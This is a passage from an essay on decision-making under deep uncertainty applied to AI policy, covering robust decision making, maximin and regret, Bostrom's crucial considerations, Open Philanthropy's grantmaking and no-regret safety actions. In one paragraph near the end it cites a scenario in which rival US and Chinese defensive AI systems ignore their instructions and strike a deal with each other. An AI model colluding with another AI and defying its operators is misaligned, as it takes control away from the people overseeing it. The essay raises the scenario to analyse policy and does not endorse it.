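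The analysis began with the existing way of managing the river. One of the goals was to keep Lake Mead, the reservoir behind Hoover Dam, above 1,000 feet. The simulations showed that the southern states were in trouble if the river's long-term average flow fell below 15 million acre-feet a year (about 18.5 cubic kilometres) and the flow also averaged less than 13 million during an eight-year drought. Such conditions had already occurred in the historical record, so the danger did not depend on a pessimistic climate model.

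The states and other interested groups then put together four packages of measures, including water conservation, wastewater reuse and desalination. In the simulations, managers added measures one at a time when reservoir levels or river flows fell too low. In futures where the water supply declined, the two packages that most often kept Lake Mead from falling too low cost between $5.5 billion and $7.5 billion a year. A package with more environmentally focused measures cost between $4.75 billion and $5.25 billion but protected the lake less well. The package limited to measures that most of the groups supported kept costs down but could do less about shortages.

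A follow-up analysis measured regret as the extra water that managers would have needed to keep the lake at 1,000 feet. Carrying on as before led to high regret in dry futures, and taking every measure at once led to high regret in wet ones, where much of the spending was unnecessary. Strategies that added measures as conditions worsened were more balanced, though none did well in every future. The follow-up also found that if the driest group of futures was about 30% likely, even all the measures under consideration would probably not be enough, and the region would need larger changes such as water markets.

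In the end, the states still had to consider probability, but they only needed to judge whether one group of dry futures was more or less likely than 30%, rather than agree on the chance of each of 23,508 futures. They could start on the least-regret measures before making that judgment.

### What robustness costs

Critics describe the search for robustness as a form of ambiguity aversion, a preference for known odds over unknown ones. Daniel Ellsberg published the standard example in 1961. One urn contains 50 red balls and 50 black ones, and another contains 100 red and black balls in an unknown mixture. Many people would rather bet on the first urn, whether the winning color is red or black. But if the chance of drawing red from the second urn is below 50%, the chance of drawing black must be above 50%, so no single estimate of its contents can justify both preferences.

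In policy, this kind of caution can produce worse results on average. Suppose the government puts the chance of severe risk at 50%. Under maximin it still chooses monitoring, which is worth 3.25 on average, although the binding rules are worth 16. If it puts the chance at 10%, under minimax regret it chooses the binding rules, which lose 3.2 on average, although monitoring would gain 1.85. Both decision rules ignore whatever the government knows about probabilities. The philosopher John Broome, whose view of climate policy Mogensen and Thorstad discuss, would have the government make its best guesses and maximise expected value.

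This advice can select a policy that is best under the best guess but terrible under other estimates that the evidence doesn't exclude. Suppose the evidence is consistent with any chance of severe risk from 5% to 50%, and the government's best guess is 22%. The binding rules then have the higher expected value, 2.6 against 2.3, but a guess of 20% would have favoured monitoring. If the true figure is 5%, the binding rules lose 5.6 on average.

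*What Makes A Good Decision?* (Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso, 2011) proposes robust satisficing as the alternative. The decision-maker decides what result would be good enough, then chooses the option that achieves it in the widest range of circumstances. If good enough means doing no worse on average than doing nothing, monitoring passes at every probability from 5% to 50%. The binding rules pass only above about 17%, which is roughly three-quarters of that range.

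Mogensen and Thorstad raise a serious difficulty with phrases like "three-quarters of that range". To measure the range, the government has to decide how much weight to give each part of it, and those weights look very much like probabilities. If it thinks every figure from 5% to 50% is equally likely to be correct, its overall estimate of the chance of severe risk is the average, 27.5%. It could then maximise expected value after all, and would choose the binding rules.

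One possible reply is that when the evidence is vague, a perfectly rational person's opinion would be vague too. The range would then describe that opinion rather than list candidates for a single correct figure, and the weights would only measure how much of the opinion supports each option. Mogensen and Thorstad suggest this reply but aren't sure it will persuade people. They point out that researchers in the field often call the probabilities "unknown", which implies that a correct figure exists.

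The reply also doesn't help someone who counts scenarios, because exactly one of them will come true. Counting them equally seems to treat them as equally likely. The count also depends on how finely the analyst divides the future. If an analyst splits the severe scenario into one where criminals misuse AI and one where humans lose control of it, and the binding rules bring +40 in both, the rules pass the +10 threshold in two of four scenarios instead of one of three.

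Mogensen and Thorstad base their own defence of satisficing on voting theory. They treat each plausible set of probabilities as a voter. Suppose 60% of the voters prefer a mixture of carbon taxes and subsidies, and 40% prefer a tax alone. If each votes only for a favourite, the mixture wins. But if a second mixture with a larger subsidy is added and the 60% split evenly between the two mixtures, the tax wins with 40%, although most voters still prefer a mixture. If voters can instead approve of every option they find good enough, most who like one mixture will approve of both, and the tax loses. This matters in policy analysis because anyone can divide one policy into several similar versions.

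The argument works only if the standard for "good enough" is fixed in advance. RDM analysts usually set it in terms of regret, which changes with the list of options, so Mogensen and Thorstad recommend an absolute standard. They also think an absolute standard is better when the aim is to prevent catastrophe, because if the Earth became uninhabitable and nothing could have prevented it, our regret in the technical sense would be zero even though the outcome was catastrophic.

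This is a good case for preferring a fixed threshold to regret, but a weaker one for preferring satisficing to expected value. Mogensen and Thorstad admit that other voting methods, which use no threshold, may be better still. They also point out that nobody can yet show from experience that robust satisficing leads to better long-term policies, because the long-term results haven't arrived. Existing evaluations of RDM mostly cover how people use the tools and what they think of them.

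### Maximin as an argument for regulating AI

Some legal scholars use maximin to argue that governments should regulate AI now. Tokson (2024), in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, responds to Narayanan and Kapoor's argument in the newsletter *AI Snake Oil* that estimates of extinction risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. Tokson answers that governments have long acted on dangers they couldn't measure precisely, including pandemics and climate change, and argues that when a new technology creates a nontrivial risk of catastrophe, policymakers should choose the policy with the best worst case. For AI, Tokson takes this to mean "meaningful regulation" and calls SB 1047 a small step in the right direction.

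This differs from the table, where maximin favoured monitoring over binding rules, because the table shows how much each action changes the outcome, whereas Tokson considers the outcome itself. Suppose that doing nothing leads to a total of 0 if progress is slow or the risk is mild, and −100 if the risk is severe. Adding each action's effects to these totals gives a worst total of −100 for doing nothing, −95 for monitoring and −60 for binding rules, so maximin now favours binding rules. The regrets stay the same because every value in a column shifts by the same amount.

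Totals are the better measure for a government responsible for its citizens' welfare, because citizens care more about whether a disaster happens than about whether a minister's policy made the difference. An official who mainly wants to avoid blame for doing harm would look at changes instead. The no-regret test is also based on changes, which may be part of its appeal to officials. It rules out actions that could make things worse, but doesn't limit how bad things can get if the government does too little.

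Maximin has problems of its own as a guide to AI policy. If the binding rules might fail, so that severe risk could still end in −100, the worst case is the same with or without them, and maximin gives no reason to prefer either option. Requiring a risk to be "nontrivial" also reintroduces probability, as "plausible" does in definitions of no-regret. Tokson accepts that regulation might be unjustified if policymakers estimate that the benefits of the innovation it impedes probably outweigh AI's harms. That is a judgement about expected value, which a strict follower of maximin would ignore.

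Tokson may not need maximin. According to the article, a survey found that most AI experts put the chance of human extinction or something equally bad at 10% or more. Tokson also argues that people can use earlier events to estimate the risk in stages, such as the chance that someone builds AI more capable than humans and the chance that its goals conflict with ours. If such estimates are even roughly right, expected value alone would justify a good deal of regulation. Maximin matters most when the probability is tiny or nobody can estimate it, but it is also hardest to defend in those cases.

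Security researchers at RAND recommend attention to bad outcomes without fully adopting maximin. In *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* (2025), Chorev and Predd say that American leaders have repeatedly failed to plan for the hardest versions of events they could partly foresee, such as the Arab revolutions. Preparing for a hard case demands much less than choosing every policy by its worst result, because a government can write an emergency plan and never use it. Frelinger and Mueller come closer to maximin in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026). They want the United States to put avoiding strategic disaster first, whatever course AI takes, while keeping its long-term options open. This also resembles satisficing, with the absence of disaster as the fixed threshold.

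In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) set out the usual argument that preparing too little for advanced AI would do more harm than preparing too much. They warn that, taken to extremes, this argument could justify almost any amount of precautionary spending, and that the harms of premature regulation are easy to overlook because nobody can count the inventions that were never pursued. They therefore favour investments that are useful in many scenarios, such as government expertise and the ability to test AI systems. They explain qualitatively why these should remain useful across scenarios, but do not calculate how each performs in each one.

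### Has anyone done this for AI?

Proposals to use these methods for AI policy go back several years. Reddel's series *Decision-Making under Deep Uncertainty*, which grew out of a 2022 talk in Berlin, introduces the simulation methods to AI governance researchers, and its second article applies them to AI governance. Lempert (2025) argues for changing policy analysis in general in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*. Lempert thinks relying on predictions can undermine trust and hinder good decisions when experts and officials are both sure to be surprised, and that working through several models with the people affected could repair some of that trust.

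*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) recommends applying RDM's way of thinking to the safety policies of leading AI companies. Mengesha argues that these policies focus on preventing accidents and contain little about how companies, governments and infrastructure operators would respond together if prevention failed. The article proposes a public registry where each of them would file its planned response to a set of scenarios, so that a public authority could look for gaps before a crisis. Like RDM, this would test plans against many futures, but people would read documents instead of running a computer model.

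Nobody appears to have published a full RDM analysis of AI policy, and the closest work has different aims. Girven reports that a RAND team ran 52 sessions of crisis games about advanced AI, using nine scenarios and more than 1,400 hours of players' time. The games show how officials hesitate and what they lack in an emergency, but 52 conversations cannot map the conditions under which a policy fails. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) uses game theory to analyse how rivals behave in the race to build advanced AI, working out which actions are most likely under different strategies and what each side would gain. An RDM study would instead search thousands of futures for the weaknesses of one proposed policy.

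The main obstacle to using RDM in AI strategy is the lack of a detailed model. The Colorado planners already had a detailed simulation of their river and dams, whereas no comparable model exists of how a licensing law would affect AI companies' behaviour. A model can be useful without being precise, though. An early RDM study that Mogensen and Thorstad describe compared carbon taxes, technology subsidies and a combination of the two in 1,611 futures. The model's projections of mid-century emissions differed by up to a factor of ten, but the analysts could still conclude that the combination was preferable if there was at least a moderate chance both of serious climate damage and of markets failing to spread new technology efficiently.

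That model at least had to reproduce 50 years of data on economic growth and energy use. A model of AI policy would have a much shorter history to match. Analysts could vary the speed of progress, the number of companies that evade the law and the share of dangerous abilities that government tests miss. They would also have to include every way they could think of that a policy might backfire. If they left out the chance that officials trust a clean test result too much, monitoring might pass in all 10,000 simulated futures, and the number of simulations would make a result caused by that omission look like strong evidence.

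## Early caution about actions that might backfire

Early planners for advanced AI expected any list of the ways a policy might backfire to be badly incomplete. Nobody had managed a transition to advanced AI before, and new arguments kept making promising plans look harmful. Many of them focused on research and recruitment and were slow to campaign for particular laws.

### Arguments that keep reversing

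The philosopher Nick Bostrom provided terms for discussing this worry in *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy* (2014). He defined a crucial consideration as an idea or fact that would overturn a plan, whereas an ordinary consideration would only adjust it. For example, a hiker might work out exactly which way to walk and how much water to carry, then notice that the magnet in the compass has come loose. The hiker's reasoning about direction relied on the needle, so it is now worthless.

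A deliberation ladder is a series of crucial considerations about the same goal that point in opposite directions. Bostrom's main example, which draws on Eric Drexler's book *Engines of Creation*, is whether to fund nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of atoms. The obvious reason to fund it is that it could bring better medicine, manufacturing and clean energy. But it could also give armies and terrorists new weapons of mass destruction, so perhaps we shouldn't fund it. If the technology is possible, though, somebody will almost certainly build it, and if responsible people refrain, irresponsible people will get there first, so we should fund it after all. However, the responsible people are already ahead, and more money would only bring the technology sooner and leave less time to prepare for the dangers.

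Hardly anyone is preparing for those dangers, and serious preparation will probably begin only when a huge development project is under way. As a made-up example, suppose a project started today would take 20 years, while one started in ten years, with better science to build on, would take 12. Starting today would bring the technology two years earlier, but it would give the world 20 years of serious preparation instead of 12. On this reasoning, surprisingly, we should launch the project immediately.

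However, superintelligent AI could remove the danger from nanotechnology, while nanotechnology would not reduce the danger from AI. If humanity has to face both eventually, it should face AI first, which is a reason to oppose funding for nanotechnology. But a small group of opponents would barely affect a national budget, and they would annoy the scientists whose help they need. They would do better to befriend the scientists and suggest safeguards.

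The advice has now reversed six times, and Bostrom sees no reason to think the last answer is final. Several of the steps are factual claims that might be wrong. For instance, if people would prepare for nanotechnology without a huge project to alarm them, the argument for starting at once fails. The example shows that anyone who has reasoned through only two or three steps should have little confidence in the answer, though it doesn't show that every question has an endless series of them.

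Bostrom thinks such ladders are less common in private life because billions of people have tried to have healthy families and successful careers, and have learned the basics from the results. Nobody has comparable experience of steering a civilisation over thousands of years. On that timescale, it can be unclear whether even a small improvement does good or harm. Bostrom imagines a secretary in Oxford's computer science department who sets up a mailing list that saves everyone time and takes almost no effort. If its main effect is to make dangerous AI arrive very slightly sooner, the secretary may have made the world slightly worse in expectation.

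Bostrom also gave some tentative verdicts in the talk. He wanted slower progress in computer hardware, because cheap computing power would leave less time to prepare and might let people build AI without understanding it. He wanted faster progress on methods for controlling AI, and thought international peace and cooperation looked good. He found it very difficult to tell whether economic growth was good or bad. The growth of effective altruism, the charitable movement the conference was about, was the only item on the list that he called "robustly good", and he gave no argument for it there.

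Bostrom advised avoiding hasty actions, especially irrevocable ones, and investing in finding the missing considerations. He also suggested changing one's plans less than each new argument seems to justify, since another argument may soon reverse its conclusion.

### What Bostrom thought was still worth doing

The last chapter of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, also from 2014, gives criteria for choosing projects despite these difficulties. According to *Superintelligence 29*, a reading group's guide to the chapter, Bostrom favours cost-effective projects that are good in many scenarios and on many moral views. He also prefers questions that need answers soon over those that later, better-equipped thinkers could settle just as well.

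Bostrom names strategic analysis and capacity building as two objectives that seem robustly good. Strategic analysis mainly means searching for crucial considerations. Capacity building means assembling capable people and well-informed donors who take the future seriously and can respond to new information. Both are attractive because neither commits anyone to a particular conclusion about strategy. A trained group can help design strict regulation if the next argument favours it, or change course if the argument opposes it.

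This works only if the group changes course. Experts who have built careers on one theory of the danger may resist the argument that refutes it, and a donor network can fund bad ideas as well as good ones. Bostrom seems to have seen the problem, because the talk recommends strengthening civilisation's tendency to use its powers well more than increasing the powers themselves. He called this "robustly desirable" but admitted that a crucial consideration could overturn it too.

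Some members of the reading group doubted the robustness criterion. One wrote that preferring robust projects to those with the highest expected value sounded like ambiguity aversion. The same reader suggested that insisting on robustness could correct for people's tendency to overestimate the good their projects will do and overlook the harm. This defence is plausible, though the reader noted that Bostrom hadn't made it.

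### The price of not knowing the sign

Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that popularised the term "transformative AI", faced the same problem when choosing grants. In 2020 Luke Muehlhauser, who led its work on AI governance, explained its choices in *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*. Open Philanthropy had difficulty finding good intermediate goals, which are concrete aims, such as a testing rule, that people pursue because they expect them to improve the eventual outcome.

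Muehlhauser gave two examples of goals that might do either good or harm. Tighter regulation in the United States and Europe might reduce the risk of catastrophe, or increase it by giving an advantage to countries with lower safety standards. Faster AI progress might make politics more cooperative by raising economic growth, or leave too little time to develop safeguards. Not knowing whether a goal would help or harm is a worse problem for a funder than doubting whether it can be achieved.

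A footnote works out how much this matters. Suppose a $1 million grant has a 60% chance of achieving nothing and a 40% chance of producing 100 units of social benefit. Its expected value is

0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 100 = 40 units,

or one unit for every $25,000. Now suppose that the chance of achieving nothing is only 40%, but there is a 20% chance of doing 100 units of harm. The expected value falls to

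0.4 × 0 + 0.2 × (−100) + 0.4 × 100 = 20 units,

so each unit costs $50,000. The grant is still twice as likely to do great good as great harm, yet it has become half as good a purchase. If the chance of harm rises to 30%, a unit costs $100,000, and at 40% the grant is worth nothing on average.

The second grant is still better than doing nothing. Open Philanthropy might reject it anyway, because it wanted each dollar to do more than a minimum amount of good and could spend the money elsewhere. Muehlhauser stressed that this was ordinary cost-benefit analysis. Both grants would fail a strict no-regret test, since even the first has a 60% chance of wasting a million dollars. Open Philanthropy was willing to risk wasting money on long shots, but it required a larger potential benefit from those that might do harm.

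In the example, the harm is exactly as large as the benefit and has a known probability. In practice, the funder had to guess the harm's size and probability, and a different guess could reverse the decision. The problem remains. Marsh writes in *Early US policy priorities for AGI* that some proposals look great at first but fail when someone traces their effects through a detailed scenario.

### Research, recruitment and saved credibility

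In 2021 Muehlhauser gave a more candid account of the disagreement. He had spent hundreds of hours discussing possible goals with experienced people in the field and found very little consensus about which ones would do more good than harm. They couldn't even agree on whether slower AI progress would make an existential catastrophe less likely. If anything, he thought, there might be less agreement than a few years earlier, perhaps because more people had joined the discussion. (A survey in 2022 later put questions about such goals to specialists.)

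Open Philanthropy therefore mostly funded work that might be useful whatever the answer turned out to be. It paid for research into how AI might develop and which goals were worth pursuing, including at GovAI, a research group then at Oxford. It also funded scholarships, career advice, and training and advice for officials, the last two through the Wilson Center and CSET, a centre at Georgetown University that studies security and new technology. It supported some advocacy, but for modest aims such as making people aware of how hard it is to be sure that an advanced AI system is safe. Its caution about laws did not extend to avoiding AI companies, and it made a grant to OpenAI in 2017.

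Muehlhauser applied the same logic in his advice to individuals, who could spend years gaining skills and a good reputation in government or industry, then use both when the decisive choices had to be made. He guessed that if this decisive period came before 2100, it would most likely begin between 2025 and 2060 and last 2 to 15 years.

The model for this approach was a success from the end of the Cold War. As the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, two American foundations funded a group of experts to study what might happen to its nuclear weapons. Their report helped persuade Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar to introduce a bill to fund dismantling and securing the weapons. By 2013 the resulting programme had eliminated more than 7,600 warheads. Because the experts had already studied the problem, they were able to act within weeks when politicians became interested. But they had a great advantage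 over AI planners, because nobody seriously doubted that fewer unguarded warheads would be better.

### Had anyone tried?

Muehlhauser's 2021 account warned that several people had tried to identify good goals and that the work was very hard. A British policy practitioner replied with some surprise that they thought almost nobody had tried, and asked where the lists of plausible goals, the scenario exercises and the attempts to build agreement were. Staff at several research institutes had said that this work was some other organisation's job. The practitioner also proposed a goal that few people would oppose, which was to ensure that the officials who will one day make important decisions about AI are well prepared to make them. One step towards it would be to establish who is responsible when the armed forces buy AI software.

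*A practical guide to long-term planning* (2021) describes how governments that plan well usually start with a broad vision, choose targets 10 to 30 years away, and work backwards to more detailed plans for the next few years. Britain, for example, has a legal target of net zero emissions by 2050, carbon budgets that look 5 to 15 years ahead, and policies intended to meet each budget. The guide recommends that people concerned about AI and other long-term risks agree on a vision for 20 or 30 years ahead and choose ten-year goals that lead towards it.

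Carbon budgets work because everyone involved knows that lower emissions are better. AI planners couldn't agree on whether faster or slower progress was better, and they couldn't have settled the question by working backwards from a desired outcome. Scenario exercises might still have helped them identify when a licensing law would backfire, which is an easier question than whether regulation is good in general.

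Muehlhauser answered that people had done a fair amount of this work in private, but it usually failed to convince anyone who didn't already share its conclusions. He added that there was no consensus even about making governments better informed, though some of the objection was that it wouldn't matter much, not that it would do harm. An action can easily be no-regret and still have too small a benefit for a foundation with a high minimum return, which would have reason to spend its money elsewhere. A government would still have little reason to remain badly informed.

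### Waiting also has a sign

Restraint looks safe only if nothing changes in the meantime. AI companies kept building larger models while the planners debated, so staying out of politics left other people to decide how fast AI developed and what rules applied to it. If slower progress would have been better, the years of restraint did harm.

Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, similarly complained that many people who feared extinction from AI were happy to avoid speeding it up but, in Grace's experience, dismissed actively slowing it down without much thought. They said that a slowdown would hand the lead to less careful countries, that worldwide coordination was hopeless, and that campaigning would offend friends at AI companies. Grace pointed out that the same people had spent years on the ambitious project of trying to design a safe superintelligence. Slowing a technology,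 by contrast, is common. For example, American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide.

The vaccine example shows that restraint is possible and that it can be a terrible mistake. Grace argued that the first guess about whether slowing AI was right should be "probably" and that the subject deserved real thought, but did not claim to know the answer.

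Muehlhauser's second grant illustrates when waiting is worthwhile. Funding it now is worth 20 units on average. If a year of research would establish for certain whether the grant does good, harm or nothing, the funder could pay only in the good case, and the average would rise to 0.4 × 100 = 40. If the delay also halves the benefit, perhaps because a law has passed or an opponent has organised, the average is 0.4 × 50 = 20, the same as funding now, and waiting gains only the money saved in the other cases. If the research reveals nothing, the funder loses whatever benefit is lost to the delay and gains nothing in return. By Muehlhauser's account, years of research had produced little agreement about which goals to pursue.

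### The unilateralist's curse

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) also gave a mathematical argument for caution in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. They considered cases where any one of several well-meaning people can take an action that affects everybody. If each person acts whenever they estimate the action's value to be positive, the most optimistic person decides for the whole group, and the most optimistic estimate is usually too high.

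One of their examples is the arrival of wild rabbits in Australia. Many landowners could have released some, but it took only one, Thomas Austin, who imported a dozen or two in 1859 because he thought they could do little harm. Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

If each of *N* people has a probability *p* of wrongly judging a harmful action to be good, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one of them acts is

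P = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ.

Suppose nobody is selfish or biased, the true value of the action is −1, and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. One person acting alone then has a 16% chance of making the mistake. The chance that at least one person makes it rises to about 50% with four people and 82% with ten.

Bostrom and colleagues propose a remedy they call the "principle of conformity", under which people become less willing to act alone. They can share their evidence, hold a vote, or demand a stronger case before acting. In one version of the model, each of four people should act only if their own estimate of the action's value is above 1, rather than above 0. If a foundation likes a risky AI policy but notices that several others have considered it and declined, it should treat their refusal as evidence against the policy.

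Other people's refusal to act is stronger evidence against acting if they reached their judgments independently. If they all read the same few essays, they will make similar errors, and the group will behave more like one person than like ten. This weakens both the unilateralist's curse and the evidence from their refusal.

The same mathematics can be a reason against restraint. When a group needs unanimous agreement to act, its most pessimistic member decides. If an action has a true value of +1 and any of five people can veto it, there is a 58% chance that at least one of them will wrongly do so. A field that waits for all its experts to agree on a policy will miss some good policies.

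Bostrom and colleagues admit that history doesn't clearly favour conformity, since much of what people now regard as progress began with mavericks whom most of their contemporaries opposed. They cite Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War, probably against the judgement of most people with access to them. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* uses this admission against their paper. Bostrom and colleagues reply that successful mavericks may be more memorable than failed ones, and that past societies may have been so deferential that a little recklessness did them good. Another response, *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, points out that people who allow for their own fallibility largely escape the curse. The curse is a good reason for an optimist to check with others before acting, but a poor reason for everybody to do nothing.

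### How the funder changed its approach

Muehlhauser (2023) recalled that good goals had earlier been hard to find, but said that much had changed since, and by April 2023 he was ready to name some policies. *12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy* included licences for developing the most advanced models, tracking of powerful chips, independent safety tests, mandatory reporting of certain accidents, and a way to shut down large computing centres quickly. He thought the United States generally regulated too much, but considered ambitious regulation justified given that half the experts who answered a survey saw a reasonable chance of an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction.

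These were personal opinions, and Muehlhauser, also an unpaid board member of the AI company Anthropic, warned that any of the policies might do more harm than good. A year earlier he had weakly favoured another policy, subsidies for American chip factories and AI research, but by 2023 he weakly expected it to do harm, partly because it would probably bring transformative AI sooner. He said more analysis could change his mind back.

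The organisation's position had moved by 2025. In *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, Berger and Oehlsen quote Muehlhauser's questions from 2020 to explain why the funder, since renamed Coefficient Giving, had begun with research, institutions and training. They write that since then AI had advanced rapidly, more experts agreed about the worst risks, researchers had observed some of the predicted misbehaviour in real systems, and governments had started to compete over AI.

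The funder now groups its work under visibility, safeguards and capacity. Visibility includes testing models for dangerous abilities and forecasting their progress, which resembles Bostrom's strategic analysis. Capacity still means training people and building institutions. The work on safeguards departs most clearly from the early caution. Berger and Oehlsen's examples of valuable work there include proposals to make large developers adopt particular safety practices, such as California's SB 53, though they say they have funded only some of the work they list.

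These changes don't settle whether tighter regulation would give an advantage to less careful countries, a question Muehlhauser raised in 2020. Competition between governments makes that question more pressing. But the new proposals are much more specific than "tighter regulation", so their likely effects are easier to trace, and faster progress has made waiting riskier. The funder also remains wary of rules that wouldn't reduce the worst risks, and it continues to support people who disagree with one another. It has funded one group that found language models could help untrained people develop new pathogens and another that found the models didn't substantially increase the risk of a biological attack.

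## What an AI safety action can be robust to

An action can be good whether powerful AI arrives in 2028 or 2045 and still turn out harmful for some other reason. Besides the arrival date, at least six things can change whether an action helps or harms: how fast AI improves, how hard it is to make AI do what people intend, what the main danger is, who leads in building AI, who carries out the action, and how its opponents respond. People who call an action robust have often checked it against only one or two of these.

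### Early or late

By March 2025, Jack Clark of Anthropic had come to think that powerful AI would probably arrive before the end of President Trump's term. But in the newsletter *Import AI 405*, Clark was wary of promoting policies that made sense only if that was right. Clark had so far stuck to four policies: building up independent organisations that test AI models, monitoring AI's effects on the economy, investing in chip factories and electricity generation, and improving security at the leading AI companies. Clark called these "no regret" because they would be useful whether powerful AI came in 2030, 2035 or 2040.

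The newsletter then lists three actions that people would probably regret if powerful AI came late. Extreme security would make a company's models harder to steal, but it would also make staff miserable and slow their work, and companies might abandon it after a few years. Mandatory testing by outsiders before each release would add cost and could provoke a backlash like the one against California's SB 1047. Dramatic public warnings about a particular misuse might win officials' attention, but if the misuse never came, the same officials might ignore the next warning. Demonstrating the misuse could also give criminals ideas, no matter when powerful AI arrives.

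Two of the three regrettable actions are stronger versions of actions on the no-regret list. The no-regret list includes better lab security and voluntary testing, while the regrettable list includes compulsory testing and security so strict that it severely frustrates engineers. Calling "lab security" or "testing" robust therefore makes little sense without saying how much of it we mean.

Clark also said the four no-regret actions would "almost certainly not" be enough if powerful systems arrived in late 2026 or 2027. Clinton's climate plan was also insufficient. Anyone who takes an early arrival seriously will need to take some actions they might regret.

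Anthropic later made one of them. In May 2026, Clark's *Import AI 455* put the chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system could train its own successor without human help at 60% or more. A month later Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which argues that AI is moving far faster than political institutions. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), Amodei wants the law to require rigorous testing of the most advanced models and to block or reverse the release of any that fail. This fits Clark's reasoning, because compulsory testing looks better the sooner people expect powerful AI. If they are wrong about the date, the drawbacks Clark described in 2025 will remain.

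### Chips and electricity

Clark's test varied only the date. It kept the assumption that better AI is welcome if companies build it securely, which many people don't share. Clark reported in *Import AI 377* (2024) that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a long-established AI safety organisation, wanted the major powers to shut down development of the most advanced AI worldwide. For someone with that aim, a chip factory would be counterproductive whether the date is 2030 or 2040. Less radical people have also had doubts, including Bostrom about faster hardware and Muehlhauser about chip subsidies.

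The test also has a problem, because it holds fixed the date when powerful AI arrives, and chip factories and power stations may change that date. An engineer can check the same drain against a wet future and a dry one because the drain doesn't affect how hard it will rain.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the investment is worth +2 whether AI arrives early or late, but that an early arrival leaves the world 20 points worse off than a late one because there is less time to prepare. If the investment raises the chance of an early arrival from 40% to 60%, its average effect is

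2 − (0.6 − 0.4) × 20 = −2.

An action can pass a no-regret test in every scenario and still do harm overall by making a worse scenario more likely. A no-regret table can't show this, because it compares results within each scenario and leaves out the action's effect on which scenario occurs.

Supporters of the investment can answer that if America doesn't build the computing power, another country will. Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) include electricity and data centres among the 23 "low-regret" recommendations in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, written for the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. They group these recommendations under extending the country's lead. The supporters' argument is reasonable, but it depends on whether an American lead is good, which has nothing to do with dates.

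### How fast, and how hard to align

An action can be robust to how quickly AI improves after it matches human experts, which is a separate question from when it matches them. AI could reach that level in 2035 and then take either six months or twenty years to far surpass them. Public reporting on how much AI research the companies have automated is worthwhile in either case. Both camps in the joint Asterisk essay agree that rapid improvement in secret would be dangerous, and that openness is worth having even if progress doesn't accelerate in this way.

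Early access for defenders is less robust to faster AI progress. Fist and colleagues mention a US government programme that gives defenders 30 days of early access to new models so they can find and repair software flaws before attackers have the same tools. This is useful when big jumps in ability are months apart, but they also consider a future in which jumps come every week or even every day. At one a week, four newer models would be waiting before the first 30 days were up, and the government would have to either hold back a growing number of models or release them before defenders had made the repairs.

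Alignment means training AI systems to behave as people intend, and nobody knows how hard it will be for systems much more capable than today's. A rule against letting current AI autonomously run critical systems, such as nuclear weapons or data centres, makes sense either way. It causes some temporary inconvenience if alignment proves easy and could prevent a disaster if alignment proves hard. Both camps in the Asterisk essay support the rule.

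Giving AI to defenders is a more surprising example of an action that isn't robust. Narayanan and Kapoor list incentives for defenders to adopt AI, for example to protect software, among measures that would help regardless of AI's future. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the group behind *AI 2027*, objects that investing in defence works against some dangers but not against misaligned AI, since the defender's own system may be misaligned. In the group's scenario, China and the United States each rely on AI for protection against the other, and the two systems ignore their instructions and make a deal. The scenario is speculative, and it gives a hospital no reason to refuse a better virus scanner today. But anyone who finds the scenario plausible can't claim that giving AI to defenders would help regardless of AI's future.

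### Which danger, and whose lead

Whether a policy helps or harms can depend on which danger is greatest. Narayanan and Kapoor use "nonproliferation" for attempts to limit how many people can obtain powerful AI, such as developer licences or bans on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. These limits can help if the main danger is an uncontrollable superintelligence, because governments can watch a handful of developers more easily than thousands. But licences increase the danger that companies or governments will abuse their power, because they protect the few who hold them. Relying on a few models also creates a technical risk, since one flaw can expose every product built on the same model, much as computer worms once spread through Microsoft Windows.

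Screening orders for synthetic DNA is a safer choice. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) recommends it because it helps against biological attacks whether or not the attacker uses AI. Screening could also be much better than it is. Clark describes an experiment in which MIT researchers lightly disguised orders for the genes of ricin, a poison, and the 1918 influenza virus. Nearly all the screening in use in October 2023 failed to stop the orders.

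Better screening neither reduces nor increases the concentration of power. It therefore meets Narayanan and Kapoor's standard that a policy "remain helpful, or at least not harmful" if its main assumptions prove wrong. This standard is weaker than no-regret.

Who leads matters most for policies that favour one side. Fist and colleagues recommend tighter controls on exports of chips and the machines that make them. These controls give the more careful side extra time if American developers are more careful than their rivals. But they help the wrong side if American developers are more reckless, or if their government would misuse a decisive advantage. The same report proposes research on verification technology, including a data centre whose activities outsiders could fully check. This research looks good whoever is ahead, because the leader could use the technology to prove it is keeping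 a promise, and others could use it to detect cheating.

A strategy can also be robust for only one country. In *Import AI 473*, Clark describes a RAND plan called "Freedom of Action", under which the United States would spend money now to keep its options open, since nobody knows how AI will develop. The plan is meant to work on many possible paths, but its stated purpose is to "secure geopolitical advantage", so a Chinese official might think it bad on all of them.

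### Who acts, and who pushes back

Whether the power to block a dangerous model does good depends on the officials who hold it. Kapoor and Narayanan cite the American government's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk as a worrying example of state control over AI. Clark's June 2024 essay, *GPT2, Five Years On*, calls policy "a ratchet" because governments rarely give powers back, so the powers a regulator receives today are likely to be the least it will have in future. Legal protection for whistleblowers and independent researchers is more robust to bad officials, because it lets many people expose problems, including those inside the government, and gives no office the power to forbid anything.

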